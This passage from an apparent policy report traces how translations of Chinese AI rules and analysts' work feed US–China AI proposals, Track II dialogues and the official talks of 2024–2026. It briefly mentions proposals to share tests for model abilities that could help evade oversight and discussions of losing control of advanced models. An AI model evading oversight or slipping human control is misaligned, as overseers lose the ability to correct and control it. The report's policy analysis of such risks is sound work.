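| Singer | Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks | None |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Other analysts, including Sheehan, Singer and Paul Triolo | None |
| Sheehan | His own summary of China's regulations | None |
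| Center for American Progress | A speech by Xi and a post by the state broadcaster | Geopolitechs, for the broadcaster's post |
| Kimmel | The expert survey and Concordia's count of 12 Track II dialogues | None |
| Godek and Elmgren (published summary) | Earlier US–China military talks | None |
| MIRI | Speeches, declarations and interviews | DigiChina, for the 2017 AI plan |

None of the 2026 publications mentions China Law Translate or the Paul Tsai China Center, and DigiChina appears once. However, the table records only names visible on the page. Most of these publications cite sources through hyperlinks, so they could link to any of the translation sites without naming them. The evidence is firmest for MIRI's memo because it has conventional footnotes.

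These proposals are also addressed to governments, mostly by people at think tanks. A footnote in a report by Congress or one of its commissions would be better evidence that someone working for the government had consulted a translation.

### Why the proposals seldom need the translated rules

Most of the proposals concern what the two governments might say to each other, so they quote speeches and diplomatic statements, which China often publishes in English itself. Of the 19 footnotes in MIRI's memo, five link to texts from Chinese state bodies, including the foreign ministry, the mission to the United Nations and TC260. The others are mostly news reports, videos, open letters and articles. None of the 19 cites any of the binding regulations that China Law Translate and DigiChina have translated.

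The memo cites DigiChina only once, to support its opening claim that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The footnote refers to the whole development plan rather than a particular passage. Sheehan's table describes the plan as mainly meant to encourage AI development, with a timetable for regulation, so it offers fairly general support for a claim about diplomacy. MIRI would probably have made the same claim without the plan, since most of the memo's evidence dates from 2023 or later.

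MIRI also cites Carnegie on who leads China's AI safety institute, and Concordia AI for an interview in which the scientist Yi Zeng compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants. His comparison is among the most striking quotations in the memo, so Concordia's selection of Chinese opinion was more useful to MIRI than DigiChina's translation.

Domestic regulation matters more when a proposal depends on what Chinese companies already have to do. Singer wrote that tests for AI in both countries were still new and "largely nonstandardized", which is reasonable for the extreme risks he was discussing. But China's 2025 standard for generative AI sets test thresholds, mostly to control content. Singer studies Chinese standards and would know the difference, but readers who had never seen CSET's translation might conclude that China had no testing standards.

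Sheehan's 2026 article draws most heavily on the regulations. He argued that Americans could learn from China's system of mandatory registration and testing without copying its censorship, and he pointed to newer rules on labelling, companion chatbots and AI agents. He named no translations, though he had linked to eight in his 2023 table and is presumably still as familiar with the texts. A short commentary has less room for sources than a research paper, which is another reason not to treat a missing citation as proof that a translation had no influence.

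### When the wording reaches the proposal

The clearest case of a translation affecting a 2026 proposal comes from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics that is outside this group. It translated a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, that many observers took as a statement of China's conditions for the talks. According to the post, the two sides should first distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quoted the translation. The second of the five results it proposed for the talks was a shared definition of "genuine security threat", and it argued that losing control of an advanced model should count as one.

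The word "security" probably translates *anquan* here too. If so, "genuine safety threat" was also a possible translation, and it would have made the think tank's argument sound more natural, because English-speaking AI researchers usually discuss loss of control under "safety", while "security" suggests hackers and weapons. The argument doesn't depend on the choice, because the think tank explains what it means, but the translator's phrase became the term it wanted the governments to define. This is much stronger evidence of the translation's influence than a link in a table.

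Kimmel warned that an agreement is worth little if the two countries define its terms differently. Kimmel's example was Xi's call, at the World AI Conference in July 2026, for AI that is "secure and controllable", which can mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. The quotation probably comes from the English text of the speech published by the Chinese government, in which case Beijing, not an American translator, chose the word "secure". Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions of AI risks and incidents first among the four functions of their proposed dialogue. People who have compared translations of Chinese rules clause by clause would be useful for that work, whether or not anyone cites them.

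### Analysts as the usual source

Many authors cite a specialist's interpretation instead of a Chinese text. In their Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander took the idea of parallel action from Sheehan, an agenda for the talks from Singer and a co-author, and views on who should attend from Triolo. They credited Sheehan nine days before his own article on the idea came out, so they must have met it somewhere else. Triolo also helped translate the 2017 plan for DigiChina. He would not appear in a count of the translations cited in the Brookings article, although MacCarthy and Schonander presumably consulted him partly because he knows Chinese policy documents.

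The same people also help to write more official publications. Stephen Clare and Conor McGlynn, who both co-wrote the Siddiqui study, worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Clare as one of its two lead writers and McGlynn as a core writer. Helen Toner of CSET was an informal reviewer. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to advise on the report. The report therefore gives these specialists an audience that few translators have, though it makes no specific policy recommendations. Its list of contributors also doesn't identify which passages each person wrote or changed.

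## The center and its peers in US–China talks on AI

The center has its most direct contact with AI policymakers through dialogues, which are less visible to outsiders than its other work. According to Lucero's biography at Yale Center Beijing, the talks he organises on AI governance bring together academics, people from companies and policymakers from both countries. The biography gives no dates, Chinese partners or results.

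Yale Law School has also held a dialogue with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where a team of scholars wrote the draft AI law of August 2023. The dialogue could bring American lawyers together with people who help shape Chinese legislation. It is unclear how much of it concerns AI, or whether the two sides have published any conclusions.

Some Yale dialogues on AI are held outside the center. In April 2023, Yale and Renmin University in Beijing held two rounds of talks on AI and US–China relations, according to Renmin University of China (2023). One of the chairs was Ted Wittenstein of Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs, which is separate from the center.

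The center's fellows also spoke at two events in Beijing in May 2026, both open to anyone who bought a 100-yuan ticket. The listings describe only what the speakers planned to cover. Lucero's session, on 18 May, was to cover disputes over AI's inputs and outputs. Daum's session, on 26 May, was with Wenjuan Zhang of Beijing Zhicheng Law Firm, who also works at a children's legal aid center. They planned to use real cases to compare how the US and Chinese legal systems decide who is responsible when AI causes harm. Yale Center Beijing mentioned self-driving cars, fraud, addiction and psychosis, and singled out the effects on children, which fits Daum's work on juvenile justice.

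### Dialogues that publish more

The best-documented comparison is the Track II dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, said at Brookings in 2025 that the dialogue began in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for it, and the teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024).

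By then the two teams had agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, including the rules on sparing civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm, and should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". They had also agreed that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams had also started a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They set each government's published definitions side by side, much as a careful translator does with *anquan*, and did not try to write common ones.

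The thirteenth round took place in Dubai in November 2025, with more than 30 participants. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). (The English account promotes Kahl to deputy secretary of defense.)

The China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, held the eighth meeting of their Track II dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The discussions were off the record, but the organisers published the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee, 2025) with a list of the delegates. Confidentiality alone doesn't explain why so little about Lucero's dialogues is public. Talks that include serving officials may need more discretion,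 and the center may also see little benefit in publicity.

The other organisations have different roles. Singer convenes Track II dialogues between AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. DigiChina mostly comments from outside the talks, as in its expert forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. An event like Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai helps researchers from many countries meet, but it is a poor place for an American and a Chinese delegation to explore a concession.

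### What lawyers can discuss

A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes AI governance as a pyramid. The tip is the risks of the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, and most US–China safety talks focus on these. The middle layer covers privacy, copyright, liability and the responsibilities of platforms. The base is AI's effect on society, including jobs and mental health. The center's Beijing events dealt mainly with the middle layer.

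Military talks are meant to stop one side from misreading the other. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has warned that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. A shared understanding of who controls a weapon may help in such a crisis, even if the two countries agree on little else.

*Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested that safety researchers exchange techniques for detecting when an AI system is behaving dangerously, and tests for abilities that could help a model evade oversight. It recommended work with low "capabilities externalities", meaning work that would do little to make the other country's models more powerful. This restriction matters less to lawyers, because court judgments on subjects such as deepfakes seldom contain military secrets.

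Lawyers can also learn from each other without agreeing on anything. An American lawyer who understands how a Chinese court assigned blame for a chatbot's advice can explain Chinese law better at home, whether or not either country changes its rules. This benefit is hard to see from outside and unlikely to appear in a summit announcement.

### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI, and their governments held the first in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, according to Geopolitechs. The newsletter called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" with no concrete results. Later that year the two sides agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. They did not formally discuss AI risks again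 for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in Concordia's newsletter.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to new talks between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks aimed to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and could start within four to eight weeks.

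The talks took four months to begin. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade consultations.

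Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. The governments agreed to a regular dialogue, with another meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used only "artificial intelligence".

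On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the public statements still didn't identify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

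Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the same interview he said the agreement covered any "major military operation", which is much narrower. Both versions are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its own November session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

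### The advice Webster and Hass gave

Before the Geneva meeting, Brookings published *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, in which Graham Webster and Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, set out what the officials should discuss. Webster had run the center's Track II dialogues for five years, so the article is a rare public sign of what someone with that experience wanted from official talks. Webster and Hass were giving their own advice, not the center's.

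Webster and Hass thought the main difficulty was that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to a "robot apocalypse". They wanted officials to choose a few specific problems and leave out disputes in which neither side would concede. Otherwise the channel might become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

| What Webster and Hass recommended | What the governments have done |
|---|---|
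| Agree that only people can decide to launch nuclear weapons | Agreed on human control in late 2024 |
| Develop common expectations for testing military AI before use | Bessent expected exchanges on testing advanced models, which is a different subject |
| Create trusted standards for sharing sensitive data, such as for climate or disease research | Not among the announced topics |
| Make systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible | Not among the announced topics |
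| Keep out American export controls and Chinese domestic surveillance | China objected to American restrictions at Geneva, and the 2026 talks began within trade negotiations |

The nuclear agreement is the clearest match. Webster and Hass had suggested it as an early win, presumably because they thought both governments were close to accepting it. The advice on export controls has fared worst. Holding the first AI exchange within the trade consultations made it harder to keep chips out of the discussion, though public accounts don't show whether anyone raised them. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

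The roadmap also looks dated in places. Webster and Hass wrote little about models that help criminals break into computers or build biological weapons, which became a main concern for both governments by 2026. Their plan also doesn't include the incident channel. Their warning about grievances has held up better. In July 2026 Hass said on the Brookings podcast that the Geneva meeting had been "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

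### Whether talking helps

Supporters of unofficial talks say people outside government can be franker. Before leaving for one such meeting, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, made this point to Vincent (2024) in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told the podcast that governments also keep "total deniability" and can adopt or ignore an idea without spending the hundred hours it may take to develop it.

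*Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (Lucero, 2024) made a stronger claim for unofficial talks, arguing that politics and institutions would continue to limit the official dialogue, while experts from the two societies could achieve much more. Lucero organises such meetings, so he has a stake in the argument, but the two-year gap after Geneva supports his point about the official dialogue. Kyle Chan of Brookings put more weight on official talks, saying at a panel reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China". The two views are compatible if Chinese experts speak more freely once their government has approved the subject.

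Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, gave a reason based more on US self-interest. She argued that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its failures and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On this view a meeting can be useful even if it produces no agreement, though that visibility also gives the Chinese participants a good reason to say less.

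The record of official talks supports the sceptics. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), wrote that recent engagement between the countries had "yielded little other than frustration". Singer judged that earlier AI dialogues had failed. Both still wanted the governments to try again, so they object more to how officials have run the talks than to holding them. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, objected to treating AI as a matter for arms control. He told the Brookings panel that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines.

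The best evidence that unofficial talks can come first concerns nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their understanding on human control in April 2024, and the governments reached theirs later that year. The incident channel is a weaker example. Xiao, who took part in the Tsinghua team's dialogue with Brookings, called for communication on AI incidents in May 2026, four months before the governments agreed to it. But Bessent also pressed for the channel before the September summit, and a hotline is an obvious idea for two nuclear powers. The order of events does not show in either case that officials took the idea from the dialogue.

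Only the people who attended could show that, and most of what they have published is favourable. Participants and hosts have reason to think the meetings were worthwhile, and those who found them useless seldom write about it. Hass said on the podcast that progress is "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. He has attended them for seven years and may be right, but by that reasoning almost any unproductive meeting can count as preparation for a later one. For the center's dialogues, even comparing dates is impossible, because Lucero's biography does not identify a proposal that a government could have adopted.
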